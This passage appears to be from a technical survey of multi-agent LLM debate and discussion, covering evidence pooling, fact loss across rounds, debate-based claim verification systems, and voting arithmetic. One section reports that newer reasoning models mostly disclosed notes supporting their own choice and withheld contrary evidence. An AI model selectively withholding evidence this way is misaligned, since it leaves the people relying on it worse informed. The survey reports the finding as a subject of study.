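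Asking agents to share everything helped less than forcing them to. On the three handwritten tasks, asking raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 46.7%. Larger groups seemed to gain less from discussion, which added 35 points with three agents and less than one point with seven. But each group size other than four agents had only five to seven tasks, and groups of six gained more than groups of five.

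Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measured the disclosure of evidence and its use separately. In their main task, agents choose between two job candidates, and the one with more positive findings is correct. The shared briefing contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical agent also has three private notes, one for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so it sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, and prefers the wrong one. If all five agents have such notes, the pooled findings favor the stronger candidate by eleven to eight. Each agent can disclose one note per round, so the three rounds are enough to disclose them all.

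The evidence pooling rate is the share of rounds in which the disclosed notes are enough to identify the right candidate. The utilization rate is the share of those rounds in which the group answers correctly. Groups almost never succeeded without enough disclosed evidence, so accuracy is roughly the product of the two rates.

GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, had a higher pooling rate and a lower utilization rate than newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The reasoning models mostly disclosed notes that supported their own choice. A typical agent would thus disclose its one note for the weaker candidate and withhold the two that would have helped. A more capable model can therefore make a group worse informed, even though it uses evidence better. In claim verification, an agent that has decided on "supported" may similarly leave out the sentence that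 casts doubt on the claim.

### Facts that drop out between rounds

In June 2026, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, introduced DelibTrace, a method for following individual facts through a discussion. They used 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes/no question on which people could reasonably differ. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the background of an issue into atomic facts, meaning short statements that make sense on their own and that someone could check. It then merges those that overlap, leaving about 12 per moral dispute and 16 per news story.
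2. GPT-5 marks the facts that could affect the answer as critical, which is about half of them for the news stories and nearly two-thirds for the disputes.
3. Each agent receives an overlapping part of the facts and an assigned answer, yes or no. Its first post must mention all of its facts.
4. In each of three rounds, the agent rewrites its view as one paragraph. It sees its own last post and those of other agents, but no longer has its list of facts.
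5. GPT-5 checks which facts appear in each post.

The Jaccard index, J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|, measures how well facts survive the discussion. It is the number of facts that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For the whole group, X contains all the facts that the agents received and Y contains those that appear in any post of the round, so the index is the share of received facts that agents still mention. The table gives this share for critical facts when every agent could read every other agent's posts. Before the discussion, it was nearly 100%.

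| Model | Disputes, round 1 | Disputes, round 3 | News, round 1 | News, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% | 46.5% | 65.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 78.3% | 92.4% | 71.5% |

The paper also reports drops of 60 to 85 points for individual agents, but these exaggerate the loss. The index for individual agents compares an agent's post with the facts that agent started with, and the score also drops when the agent adds facts from others. An agent that keeps all four of its original facts and adds four new ones scores only 50%.

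Agents would lose some evidence even without discussion, because they have to write a new paragraph each round. Wan and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4.1 agents revise their posts on the news stories without seeing anyone else's. These agents lost 19.2 points of critical facts, compared with 67.8 in the full discussion, so most of the loss came from the exchange.

The agents' answers also converged. For GPT-4.1, the entropy of the answers fell steadily over the rounds. Entropy is H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of agents giving each answer, and it is highest when the group is evenly split and zero when everyone agrees. Compression seems to explain the loss of facts better than this convergence does, because agents instructed to be stubborn stayed much more divided but kept hardly any more facts. On a five-point scale of abstraction, the surviving facts averaged 2.73 and the lost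 ones 2.33, so specific details were more likely to be lost. GPT-4.1, which lost the most facts, also wrote the shortest summaries in a separate test on news articles.

It is unclear whether mixing models helps. On the news stories, a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen agents kept 59.8% of critical facts. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that diversity slows the loss, but groups made up of only one of these models kept 56% on average, and the Gemini and Qwen groups each kept more than the mixed group.

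How much the lost facts affect the final answer is less certain. On moral disputes where people nearly all agreed and a single model with the full background was right, the group's majority was wrong 19.2% of the time. Because the single model was right in all of these cases, the group could only match it or do worse. The groups may also have made mistakes because of the answers they had to defend at the start.

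### What each study can detect

A group can also lose facts and still answer correctly. Wan, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) with OffQuery, a benchmark that scores both the group's answer and its written account of the case. When they divided reliable patient information among GPT-4o agents, the score for the account fell from 0.88 to 0.58. Accuracy fell less, from 94.3% to 87.8% on questions that the shared facts could settle and from 91.0% to 79.7% on questions that also needed private facts.

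| Study | Fact never stated | Fact stated but ignored | Fact dropped later |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench | Yes, by forcing disclosure | Partly, by adding a summariser | No, earlier messages stay in view |
| Hiring task | Yes, from the disclosed notes | Yes, from the utilization rate | No, disclosed notes stay in view |
| DelibTrace | No, first posts must state every fact | No, it tracks mentions and not use | Yes, round by round |
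| OffQuery | Only that a fact is missing at the end | No | Only that a fact is missing at the end |

The design of the discussion determines which failures can occur. In DelibTrace, a fact that no post mentions in one round is unavailable in the next. Groups in which each agent wrote one sentence and only the last round was logged had the same weakness. A permanent list of disclosed evidence would remove it.

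### Consilience: asking for the missing facts

Babu and colleagues published a remedy, Consilience, in August 2026. It keeps the whole discussion visible and controls who speaks next and on what topic. Before each turn, every agent reports how probable it thinks each answer is. A program uses these reports and the latest message to estimate how uncertain and divided the group is, whether the message repeated old points or added evidence, how long the discussion has become, and whether the group grew confident too early.

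A controller then chooses one of four requests. Requests to challenge the leading answer or explain a disagreement go to the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average. Requests for a new fact or a brief piece of relevant evidence go to the agent that has spoken least, since it probably has the most left to disclose. In the museum example, the group might be confident of "supported" after two messages about opening hours. The controller would ask for a challenge and, if the discussion kept repeating itself, would turn to the agent that had said least, perhaps agent C, which has the date.

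The best controller was a set of fixed rules. Over 12 models on HiddenBench, it averaged 83%, against 26% when agents took turns and 70% when each agent had every fact but could not discuss them with the others. On a second benchmark of generated travel-planning tasks, the best controller reached 67%, against 50% for taking turns.

The 83% was measured with an extra step that tries every permitted request on a copy of the discussion and replaces the controller's choice if another request would have worked much better. The step's statistical guarantee covers the program's own score for the next turn, not the correctness of the answer. The step also takes a lot of computation, because every trial needs a new message and new reports from all the agents. It seems to add little, since the same rules averaged 82% on the same models without it.

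The comparison with taking turns probably overstates the controller's benefit. Consilience shows agents which facts only they can see and encourages them to share relevant evidence, while the standard HiddenBench prompt does neither. Li and colleagues obtained a similar gain without a controller. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading answer might be wrong. The agents then weighed the evidence and voted. On 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

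Babu and colleagues' own tests also suggest that getting agents to state facts matters most. Averaged over the controllers, the score fell by 4.6 points without the request for brief evidence, by 3.8 without the request for a new fact, and by 1.2 without the challenge. Removing the request to explain a disagreement did not lower the score.

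## Systems that debate over retrieved evidence

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave the agents the facts, but systems that check real claims usually have to search for them. A debating system may beat a single agent because it has better evidence, more calls to the model or extra training, and the debate itself may add little.

### DebateCV: two fixed sides and a judge

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debating Truth*, modelled their system, DebateCV, on the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, whose staff debate one another's verdicts. DebateCV takes a claim and a set of evidence as input and does no searching of its own. For the tests, the evidence came either from AVeriTeC's annotators or from the search method of HerO, a single-agent system that had the best retrieval in an earlier competition on that dataset. The procedure has five steps:

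1. Two debaters and a judge (the "Moderator") receive the claim and the same evidence. The judge's prompt also defines the four AVeriTeC labels.
2. The affirmative debater argues that the claim is true and cites the content and web address of each piece of evidence it uses.
3. The negative debater reads this argument and argues that the claim is false.
4. The judge summarises what was new in the round, notes what is missing from each side's case and decides whether to continue. Its instructions are to stop once the debaters only repeat themselves. If it stops, it gives a verdict and a justification.
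5. If it continues, the debaters answer each other. After three rounds, a final prompt makes the judge choose a label.

A claim therefore takes three model calls if the judge stops after one round, and about ten at most.

One test claim was that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. A single agent answered "conflicting evidence" because some of the evidence mentioned 27 October. In the debate, the affirmative debater cited the 52 to 48 vote on 26 October. The negative debater replied that "confirmed" could refer to 27 October, the day she took up her duties. The judge treated this as a dispute about wording and correctly answered "supported".

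The debaters cannot choose their sides, so one of them often has to defend a weak position. In a debate over whether the New York Post had endorsed Donald Trump's re-election, the debater arguing against the claim could only point out that the newspaper had expressed reservations.

### Why judges drift towards neutral verdicts

He and colleagues found that an untrained judge overused the two neutral labels, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as judge and evidence from the search method, it gave "not enough evidence" to 9.4% of the claims that should have had another label, and "conflicting evidence" to 26.2%. For a single agent without a debate, the rates were 4.5% and 12.6%.

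They suggest that the judge conforms to both debaters and avoids contradicting either. This isn't conformity in Asch's sense, because there is no majority to follow. A simpler explanation is that the debate always contains a case for each side, even when the evidence points only one way. The label "conflicting evidence" may then reflect the disagreement between the debaters rather than the evidence about the claim. The prompts also encourage this label, because they reserve decisive labels for claims that are "fully supported" or "directly contradicted" and tell the judge to look for gaps in both cases after every round. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

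Even without debate, judges can choose "not enough evidence" more often than human annotators do. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, 45 of which annotators had labelled "not enough evidence". The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 chose that label for 93 claims, and the 27-billion-parameter version chose it for 151. One claim named two men who went to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The smaller model answered "supported", as the annotators had, while the larger one answered "not enough evidence". The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger model arguably followed its instructions more closely than the annotators followed theirs.

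The opposite error, picking a side when the evidence conflicts, is also common. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested judges without a debate on 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled as conflicting. Four recent models answered "supported" or "refuted" on 21.3% to 48.0% of them, although the prompt explained the conflicting label in detail and gave three examples of its use. These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, who counted neutral verdicts on claims that should have had a different label, because a judge that is bad at telling real conflict from apparent conflict can make both mistakes. However, models may notice the conflict and still pick a side. When Xu asked two of the models in a fresh conversation whether the evidence had two sides, they said yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had made this error.

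### Training the judge on corrected debates

He and colleagues found no public collection of fact-checkers' debates to train the judge on, so they generated one. They ran the untrained system on 3,068 claims from AVeriTeC's training set, using the annotators' evidence, and compared its verdicts with the labels. In the final version of the paper, from 2026, 936 of the debates needed correction. For each one, another agent, the corrector, received the debate and the correct label and wrote a justification that led from the debate to the label. The researchers then trained the judge on the debates with correct verdicts and justifications.

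The first version of the paper describes two stages of training. In the first, the judge learned to reproduce its own correct verdicts. The second used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred one of two answers. The preferred answer was the corrected verdict with its new justification, and the other was the judge's original mistake.

The corrector has to defend the label even if the label is wrong or the debate gives no good reason for it. A judge trained on such justifications may learn which verdicts are common in AVeriTeC instead of how to weigh arguments. The accuracies in the first version, measured on 500 other AVeriTeC claims, suggest that this happened to some extent.

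| Method | Model that gives the verdict | Annotators' evidence | Retrieved evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4% | 45.6% | 25.8% |
| DebateCV, untrained | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% | 53.4% | 46.0% |
| Single agent, trained (HerO's model) | Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4% | 70.2% | 57.6% |
| DebateCV, first stage only | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| DebateCV, both stages | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.4% | 72.0% | 65.0% |
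| Single agent | GPT-4o | 64.2% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Vote of three agents | GPT-4o | 71.2% | 54.4% | 47.6% |
| Two cooperating agents | GPT-4o | 75.2% | 57.0% | 40.6% |
| DebateCV, untrained | GPT-4o | 75.8% | 57.4% | 41.6% |

The fully trained system was right 65.0% of the time with no evidence. A system that always answered "refuted", the most common label in AVeriTeC, would do almost as well. A judge with no evidence should answer that it doesn't have enough. The second stage of training seems to have taught the judge to guess well when it had little evidence. It added 18.2 points with no evidence, but only 4.8 with retrieved evidence and 2.2 with the annotators' evidence.

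Training also reduced the rates of false neutral verdicts to 2.0% and 1.5%. These rates alone don't show that training fixed the drift, because a judge that never gave a neutral verdict would score zero on this measure and get every neutral claim wrong.

### Where DebateCV's gain comes from

In the final version, He and colleagues report that DebateCV is 2.6 to 5.8 percentage points more accurate than HerO, depending on the evidence. HerO is a fair baseline in that it had the same evidence and its developers had also trained it on the task.

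DebateCV and HerO didn't use the same amount of computation. HerO's model reads the evidence and answers, while DebateCV adds two debaters that run on another model, GPT-4o-mini. According to the first version of the paper, DebateCV read 7,041 tokens and wrote 1,817 per claim, compared with 809 and 424 for an untrained single agent. The final version puts the cost at $0.0022 per claim, which is trivial for a newsroom, but the extra calls might have helped even without a debate. For example, several trained judges could have voted, or one could have read an ordinary analysis by GPT-4o-mini before answering. Without such controls, the gain can only be attributed to the combination of debate, the additional model and judge training.

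In the first version, DebateCV led the trained single agent by 3.0 points with the annotators' evidence, by 1.8 with retrieved evidence and by 7.4 with none. This is a further reason for doubt, because if debate helped mainly by making agents read the evidence more carefully, the lead should have been largest with the annotators' evidence. Some of the lead may come from information about the claims in GPT-4o-mini's training data, and some from the judge's training.

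The results with an untrained judge are mixed. With GPT-4o, the debate used cheaper debaters and did much better than a single agent, but it beat two cooperating agents by only 0.6 points, a difference of three claims with the annotators' evidence. It is therefore unclear whether arguing opposite sides matters. With Llama, the results conflict between the two versions of the paper. In the first version, the untrained debate beat a single agent by more than seven points with either kind of evidence. In the final version, it scored 53.8%, compared with 62.4% for the single agent reasoning step by step.

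### Tool-MAD: new searches in every round

DebateCV fixes its evidence before the debate begins. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets two debaters, neither with a fixed side, search again in each round with different tools. One searches a store of Wikipedia articles by similarity of meaning, and the other uses Tavily, a web search engine built for language models.

1. Each debater receives the claim and writes a search query. Its tool returns three documents.
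2. Each debater explains what its documents show and ends with "supports", "refutes" or "not enough info".
3. A program scores both answers. If the debaters agree and their scores are high enough, their shared verdict is final.
4. Otherwise, each debater sees the other's answer and its own last query, and may keep the query or write a new one. It then searches and answers again.
5. If three rounds pass without an acceptable agreement, a judge reads the claim, the debate and the average scores, and gives the verdict.

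The judge is thus a fallback, mostly for debaters that still disagree. It can also overrule debaters that agree but have low scores.

In one case, the claim gave a number of runs batted in (RBIs) for the baseball player Mel Ott. The first queries returned figures for single seasons, and the verdict was "not enough info". A new query for "total career RBIs" found the total of 1,860, which settled the claim. Debate over fixed evidence can't retrieve missing information like this.

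The scores come from RAGAS, a set of measures for systems that answer from retrieved documents. Faithfulness is the share of statements in an answer that its documents support:

F = number of supported statements / number of statements

A language model splits the answer into statements and checks each one. If an answer makes five statements and the documents support four, its faithfulness is 0.8.

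For answer relevance, a language model reads the answer and writes n questions that it could be answering. The score is their average similarity to the original question q, which here is the claim:

AR = (1/n) × Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Jeong and colleagues call the two scores together the stability score. They require at least 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance, cut-offs that they chose after looking at how the scores were distributed. (The published algorithm compares each agent's running total with the thresholds, so two rounds with a faithfulness of 0.4 would pass. The text describes a check on each round's own scores, which makes more sense.)

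Neither score measures whether a verdict is correct. An answer that accurately repeats an irrelevant or false document is perfectly faithful. Answers that support and refute a claim could both lead to the question of whether it is true, so both could score high on relevance. Correct answers still scored higher on average on all four fact-checking datasets, and using the scores to control the debate raised accuracy on each, by up to 4.5 points. The scores are a useful warning sign, but agents that read the same misleading page could agree on a wrong verdict and still score high.

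### Separating Tool-MAD's evidence from its debate

Jeong and colleagues tested Tool-MAD on 200 randomly chosen claims from each dataset. The claims in FEVER and FEVEROUS are based on Wikipedia, and those in FAVIQ come from questions that people asked. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Evidence | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | None | 62.0% | 37.0% | 56.0% | 33.0% |
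| Single agent | Document store | 62.0% | 24.0% | 66.0% | 24.0% |
| MAD, an earlier debate system | None | 71.0% | 36.5% | 68.0% | 36.0% |
| MADKE, an earlier debate system | Retrieved once, before the debate | 72.0% | 66.0% | 75.5% | 58.5% |
| Tool-MAD with two document-store agents | Document store | 67.5% | 60.5% | 68.5% | 56.5% |
| Tool-MAD with two search agents | Web search | 67.0% | 60.5% | 68.5% | 55.5% |
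| Tool-MAD | Both | 73.0% | 71.5% | 77.5% | 62.0% |

The single agent is a poor baseline. It could search repeatedly, but only in the document store, and on average it did worse than the same model with no evidence. Jeong and colleagues attributed the failures to irrelevant or incomplete documents, a problem that a second tool might have fixed without a debate. They also didn't match the number of model calls. A single agent with both tools and as many searches as the debating agents would have been a better baseline.

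Most of the improvement seems to come from evidence. Averaged over the datasets, MAD scored 52.9%, MADKE 68.0% and Tool-MAD 71.0%. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B, however, MADKE reached only 56.5% and Tool-MAD 74.0%. But MADKE also did slightly worse than that model alone, so it may simply have worked badly with Llama.

The most informative comparison is between Tool-MAD, which gives its two agents different tools, and the versions in which both agents had the same tool. The debate procedure was the same, and using different tools added between 5.5 and 11.0 points, so the gain comes from the variety of the evidence. Rewriting the queries added much less: 2.5 points on FEVEROUS, 2.0 on FEVER, 1.0 on AVeriTeC and none on FAVIQ, or at most five claims out of 200. On FEVER, accuracy rose until the third round and fell slightly in the fourth.

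Tool-MAD's score of 62.0% on AVeriTeC may not be better than always answering "refuted", since the score for that strategy falls within Tool-MAD's 95% confidence interval of 56% to 69%. The prompts offer only three labels and leave out "conflicting", so any claims in the sample with that label would count as errors.

Live search can return the article from which a dataset took its label, which makes the task too easy. It can also find news more recent than the label. When checking a claim about the police chief of Fort Myers, Florida, the search agent found that the chief had recently died and answered "refutes", while the label, from an earlier date, was still "supports".

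### Debating only when the articles disagree

A debate over every claim is wasteful if most are easy. Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, start a debate only when the articles that their system finds disagree about a health claim. The system uses GPT-4o and the Brave search engine. It picks out two key terms in the claim, writes five queries and collects ten articles. For each article a, the model decides three things:

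- r(a) is 1 if the article covers both key terms and 0 if not.
- w(a) is a weight from 0 to 6, with one point for each feature of a scientific report that the article contains, such as an experimental setup or a section on limitations.
- v(a) is +1 if the article supports the claim and −1 if it refutes it.

The agreement score is the weighted average of the verdicts:

σ = Σ r(a) w(a) v(a) / Σ r(a) w(a)

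The system labels a claim supported if σ is at least 0.7 and refuted if σ is −0.7 or lower. Any score in between leads to a debate. Suppose that articles with weights of 6 and 4 support a claim and one with a weight of 2 refutes it. The score is (6 + 4 − 2) / 12 = 0.67, so the claim goes to a debate.

One debater then receives passages from supporting articles, and the other from an equal number of refuting articles. A judge may end the debate after any round and must choose a side after five rounds. Neither articles nor claims can receive a neutral verdict, so an article that mentions both key terms but doesn't settle the claim still counts for one side.

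Chen and colleagues used SciFact, which contains claims based on biomedical papers, and TREC-Health and HealthFC, which contain everyday health questions and claims. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

| | SciFact (188 claims) | TREC-Health (113) | HealthFC (327) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score only | 85.5 | 78.3 | 74.3 |
| Agreement score and debate | 83.1 | 81.4 | 82.4 |
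| Best earlier system, without debate | 87.8 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| Claims settled without debate | 64.9% | 50.1% | 58.1% |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison because both methods start from the same articles. Debate raised scores on two datasets and lowered them on SciFact. The 8.1-point gain on HealthFC is large, especially since only about two in five claims went to debate. But debate required extra calls and a closer reading of the articles, and a single judge that read the same passages might have gained as much.

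Giving both sides the same number of articles may also have mattered. It prevents ten similar web pages from outweighing one good study, but it also hides from the judge how lopsided the evidence is.

The best earlier system is StepByStep, in which a single model asks questions and searches for answers over several turns. Chen and colleagues ran it with the same model and search engine as their own system, but they did not match the number of calls, and the two systems may have retrieved different articles. Their system scored 0.8 points higher on TREC-Health and 1.4 points higher on HealthFC. They report the best of three runs for every method, so these leads are too small to mean much.

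### ED2D and its effect on readers

A fact-checking system can also influence what people believe. *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues) tested this with ED2D, in which two teams of four GPT-4o agents argue that a claim is true or false. The teams make opening statements, rebut each other, debate freely and make closing statements. During the free debate, the system searches Wikipedia for up to five people, things or concepts from the claim and marks each passage as supporting, refuting or neutral. A panel of judges then divides seven points between the teams for each of five qualities, which rules out a tie. One of the qualities is clarity, so a team can earn points for good writing regardless of the evidence.

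For the main test, the researchers collected Snopes25, a set of 448 claims that the fact-checking website Snopes examined between January and June 2025. GPT-4o's training data ended earlier, so it was unlikely to contain the answers.

| Method on Snopes25 | Without retrieved evidence | With retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, direct answer | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Single agent, step-by-step reasoning | 66.7% | 68.0% |
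| Single agent, revising its own answer | 65.0% | 69.3% |
| Two debaters and a judge | 68.5% | 70.7% |
| The five-stage debate (D2D without evidence, ED2D with it) | 74.1% | 77.9% |

Evidence added 3.8 points to the five-stage debate and 9.4 to the simplest single agent. With evidence, ED2D was still 8.5 points ahead of the best single agent. The baselines had a comparable search module, though not necessarily the same passages, so evidence probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The number of calls might explain it, since ED2D uses eight debaters and several judges, and Han and colleagues didn't test a single agent with that many attempts. An ordinary debate was only 1.3 points better than the best single agent, so the advantage depends on something in the larger procedure.

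RoBERTa, a small classifier trained for the task and given no retrieved evidence, scored 75.3%. This suggests that the wording or topic of a Snopes claim is often a clue to whether it is true.

To measure persuasion, Han and colleagues recruited 200 people and showed each ten true and ten false claims. Half saw only claims that ED2D had classified correctly, and the other half saw only claims that it had misclassified. Within each half, groups of 25 read no explanation, ED2D's verdict and debate, the Snopes article, or both. The table shows how often participants judged the claims correctly.

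| Material | ED2D right, false claims | ED2D right, true claims | ED2D wrong, false claims | ED2D wrong, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63.6% | 67.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| ED2D | 80.4% | 81.2% | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| Snopes | 85.6% | 88.8% | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 88.0% | 92.4% | 68.0% | 75.6% |

ED2D was nearly as persuasive as professional fact-checkers when it was right, and it misled readers about as strongly when it was wrong. Adding a mistaken debate to a correct Snopes article lowered accuracy by 13.2 points on false claims and 7.2 on true ones. Given ED2D's error rate on Snopes25, the effects in the table suggest that its debates would still raise accuracy, compared with no explanation, by a net of about ten points on false claims and six on true ones, much less than Snopes articles did.

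The experiment can't show whether the debate format persuaded people, because they also saw ED2D's verdict, and no group saw a verdict alone or a single agent's explanation. Some of the benefit carried over to a follow-up in which participants judged ten new claims without help. Those who had read correct ED2D debates got 75.9% right, compared with 66.9% for those who had read no explanations.

### Specialised agents without a debate

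In *Multi-LLM Agents Architecture for Claim Verification*, Fenza, Furno and colleagues gave four agents different jobs instead of opposing sides. One looks for facts, one examines the historical and political context, one looks for media bias and one assesses public sentiment. Each can search Google and ask the others for help. A fifth agent, without tools, reads their reports and decides whether the claim is supported or refuted. All five run on Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google.

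The researchers used the 13,332 FEVER development claims with one of those two labels. They then removed the agents that most often failed to finish their work.

| Agents that investigate | Reported accuracy | No clear verdict | Accuracy if unclear verdicts count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 78.0% | 10.65% | 69.7% |
| Without public sentiment | 78.7% | 8.89% | 71.7% |
| Facts and context only | 85.3% | 1.8% | 83.8% |

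Fenza and colleagues left unclear verdicts out of their accuracy figures. The last column includes them, which makes the benefit of removing agents look even larger. The other two agents were little help because FEVER's claims are mostly plain statements of fact, and public sentiment about them is irrelevant. The sentiment agent failed to finish 42.35% of its tasks, and it had failed in 91.73% of the cases without a clear verdict.

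The study doesn't test a single Gemma2-9B agent with Google search. Its strongest baseline, at 73.7%, is an older method that uses GPT-2 XL, a much weaker model, to measure how predictable a claim is given the evidence. That baseline also doesn't use the same search tool or a comparable number of calls. The results therefore show that badly chosen roles do harm, but not that several agents are better than one.

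### Holding the evidence fixed

Pavlíček and colleagues supply some of the missing controls, although their system, "Tribunal", is not a debate in the usual sense. Two agents separately propose quotations for or against a claim. A program checks that the quotations are real, and an auditor reads each one without knowing which side proposed it. The program then derives a verdict from the quotations that pass, or abstains if none do.

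Every method had the same passages for each of the 300 claims and could not search for more. A single judge using the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model was right on 186 claims. When the researchers asked it five times, with the passages in a different order each time, the majority verdict was right on 196. The Tribunal, with the same model in every role, was right on only 164, because it abstained on 132 claims. It was more useful combined with the judge. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one, and the judge's verdict otherwise, gave the right answer on 195 claims.

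The vote used about 19,000 tokens per claim and the combination about 21,000. With roughly the same number of tokens, specialised roles improved on the single judge by no more than repeated questions did. Studies comparing methods at equal compute on other tasks have had mixed results. In this study, the two methods gained about three points each, while just reordering the passages changed whether the answer was right on 8% of the claims.

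In an earlier test by the same team, the agents used web pages the system had retrieved from an archive. The Tribunal was right on 47 of 100 claims in one sample and 36 of 100 in another, compared with 50 and 39 for the single judge. It made about twelve times as many model calls as the single judge. Both did worse than always answering "refuted", which would have been right on 66 and 60.

A stronger model does not guarantee that discussion will improve accuracy either. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, August 2026), three GPT-5.5 agents discussed fixed evidence for two rounds. Compared with a single GPT-5 mini agent, the group was 8.5 points more accurate on VitaminC but 4.4 points less accurate on SciFact, where debate also hurt in the health study. The models differ, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the discussion. Compared with a single reasoning model on VitaminC, the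 group was 1.3 points less accurate.

Most second-round messages added little new information. The group differed from the single agent mainly in how readily it accepted a claim as supported. On VitaminC, the group accepted 76.4% of the supported claims and the single agent 58.4%, with almost no difference on the other claims. On RAGTruth, a set of answers generated from retrieved documents, the group rejected more of the unsupported answers but also more of the supported ones.

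## Whether debate beats a single agent at the same cost

A debate makes many more model calls than a single agent does, so it can raise accuracy even if the discussion itself doesn't help. The extra calls provide more samples, and a vote cancels out some random mistakes. They also give every agent a second look at the question. Majority voting without debate controls for the extra samples, and self-correction controls for the second look. Only the accuracy that debate adds beyond those controls can be attributed to the exchange of reasons. Most of the fact-checking systems with reported gains from debate were not tested against these controls.

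The comparison also depends on how researchers measure compute. A debate can make as many calls or write as many tokens as a single-agent method and still read far more text, because its agents reread one another's messages in every round.

### What a vote gains without discussion

Suppose three agents each judge a claim correctly 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and there are only two labels. The majority is right when all three agents are right or exactly two are:

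0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time without any discussion. With five such agents it is right 83.7% of the time, and with nine, 90.1%. Voting lowers accuracy when each agent is right less than half the time, so three agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct vote only 35.2% of the time.

Real agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose all three agents give the same answer on a share c of the claims, with 70% accuracy, and answer independently on the rest. The vote's accuracy is then 0.7c + 0.784(1 − c). It falls to 74.2% when c is one half, which halves the gain over a single agent, and to 70% when c is 1, which removes the gain entirely.

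Copies of one model also tend to get the same claims wrong, because some claims are hard for that model. Suppose each copy is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the claims and 30% of the time on the others, which still averages 70%. A vote of three gets 89.6% of the easier claims right but only 21.6% of the harder ones, or 76.0% overall. Extra votes push accuracy towards 100% on the easier claims and towards zero on the harder ones. Overall accuracy peaks at about 81% and settles at 80% with very many votes. Improving accuracy on the harder claims requires something other than counting votes, such as a good argument.

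Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, measured how far the errors of different models overlap. Pairs of models looked for mistakes in GPT-4's answers. A perfect referee who sided with whichever model was right would have cut the better model's errors by 18% to 77%, depending on the pair and the task. If two agents were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, the referee would cut errors by 70%, from 30% of the items to the 9% that both got wrong. Where the reduction was small, the models shared many errors or one of them was weak. Errors overlapped less between models from different companies.

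### The argument that debate adds nothing on average

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) gave an early theoretical reason to doubt that debate helps. Estornell and Liu assume that a model infers an underlying idea from the question and its peers' answers, then writes its own answer from that idea alone. If all the agents are copies of one model, the chance that another round changes the most likely idea approaches zero as the group grows. The group settles on the majority's view, even when that view is a misconception the copies share.

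Their experiments did show gains from debate. For example, six GPT-3.5 agents scored 84% on yes/no questions after ten rounds of debate, compared with 80% for one model answering once. But a vote of six answers without debate might have done as well.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made a more general argument. Their model of an agent works like an urn of coloured balls:

1. An agent starts with, say, seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. It draws its answer at random, so it is right 70% of the time.
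2. It reads every agent's answer, including its own, and adds one ball for each.
3. It draws its next answer from the new mixture.

With three such agents, 2.1 of the three answers are right on average. The expected share of balls for the right answer after one round is (7 + 2.1) / (10 + 3) = 0.7, the same as before the round. In any one debate the share may rise to 10/13 if all three agents were right, or fall to 8/13 if only one was, but these changes cancel out on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. If p is an agent's belief in the right answer, then by the theorem the expected value of p after the next round equals its current value.

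The theorem is about the average agent. In the same model, discussion makes the group's vote slightly less accurate. Once the agents have read the same answers, the chance results of the first draw affect them all, so their later errors are correlated. In the example, a vote is right 78.4% of the time before the discussion and 78.0% after one round. If the agents begin with much weaker beliefs, worth one ball in total instead of ten, the vote after one round is right only 74.5% of the time.

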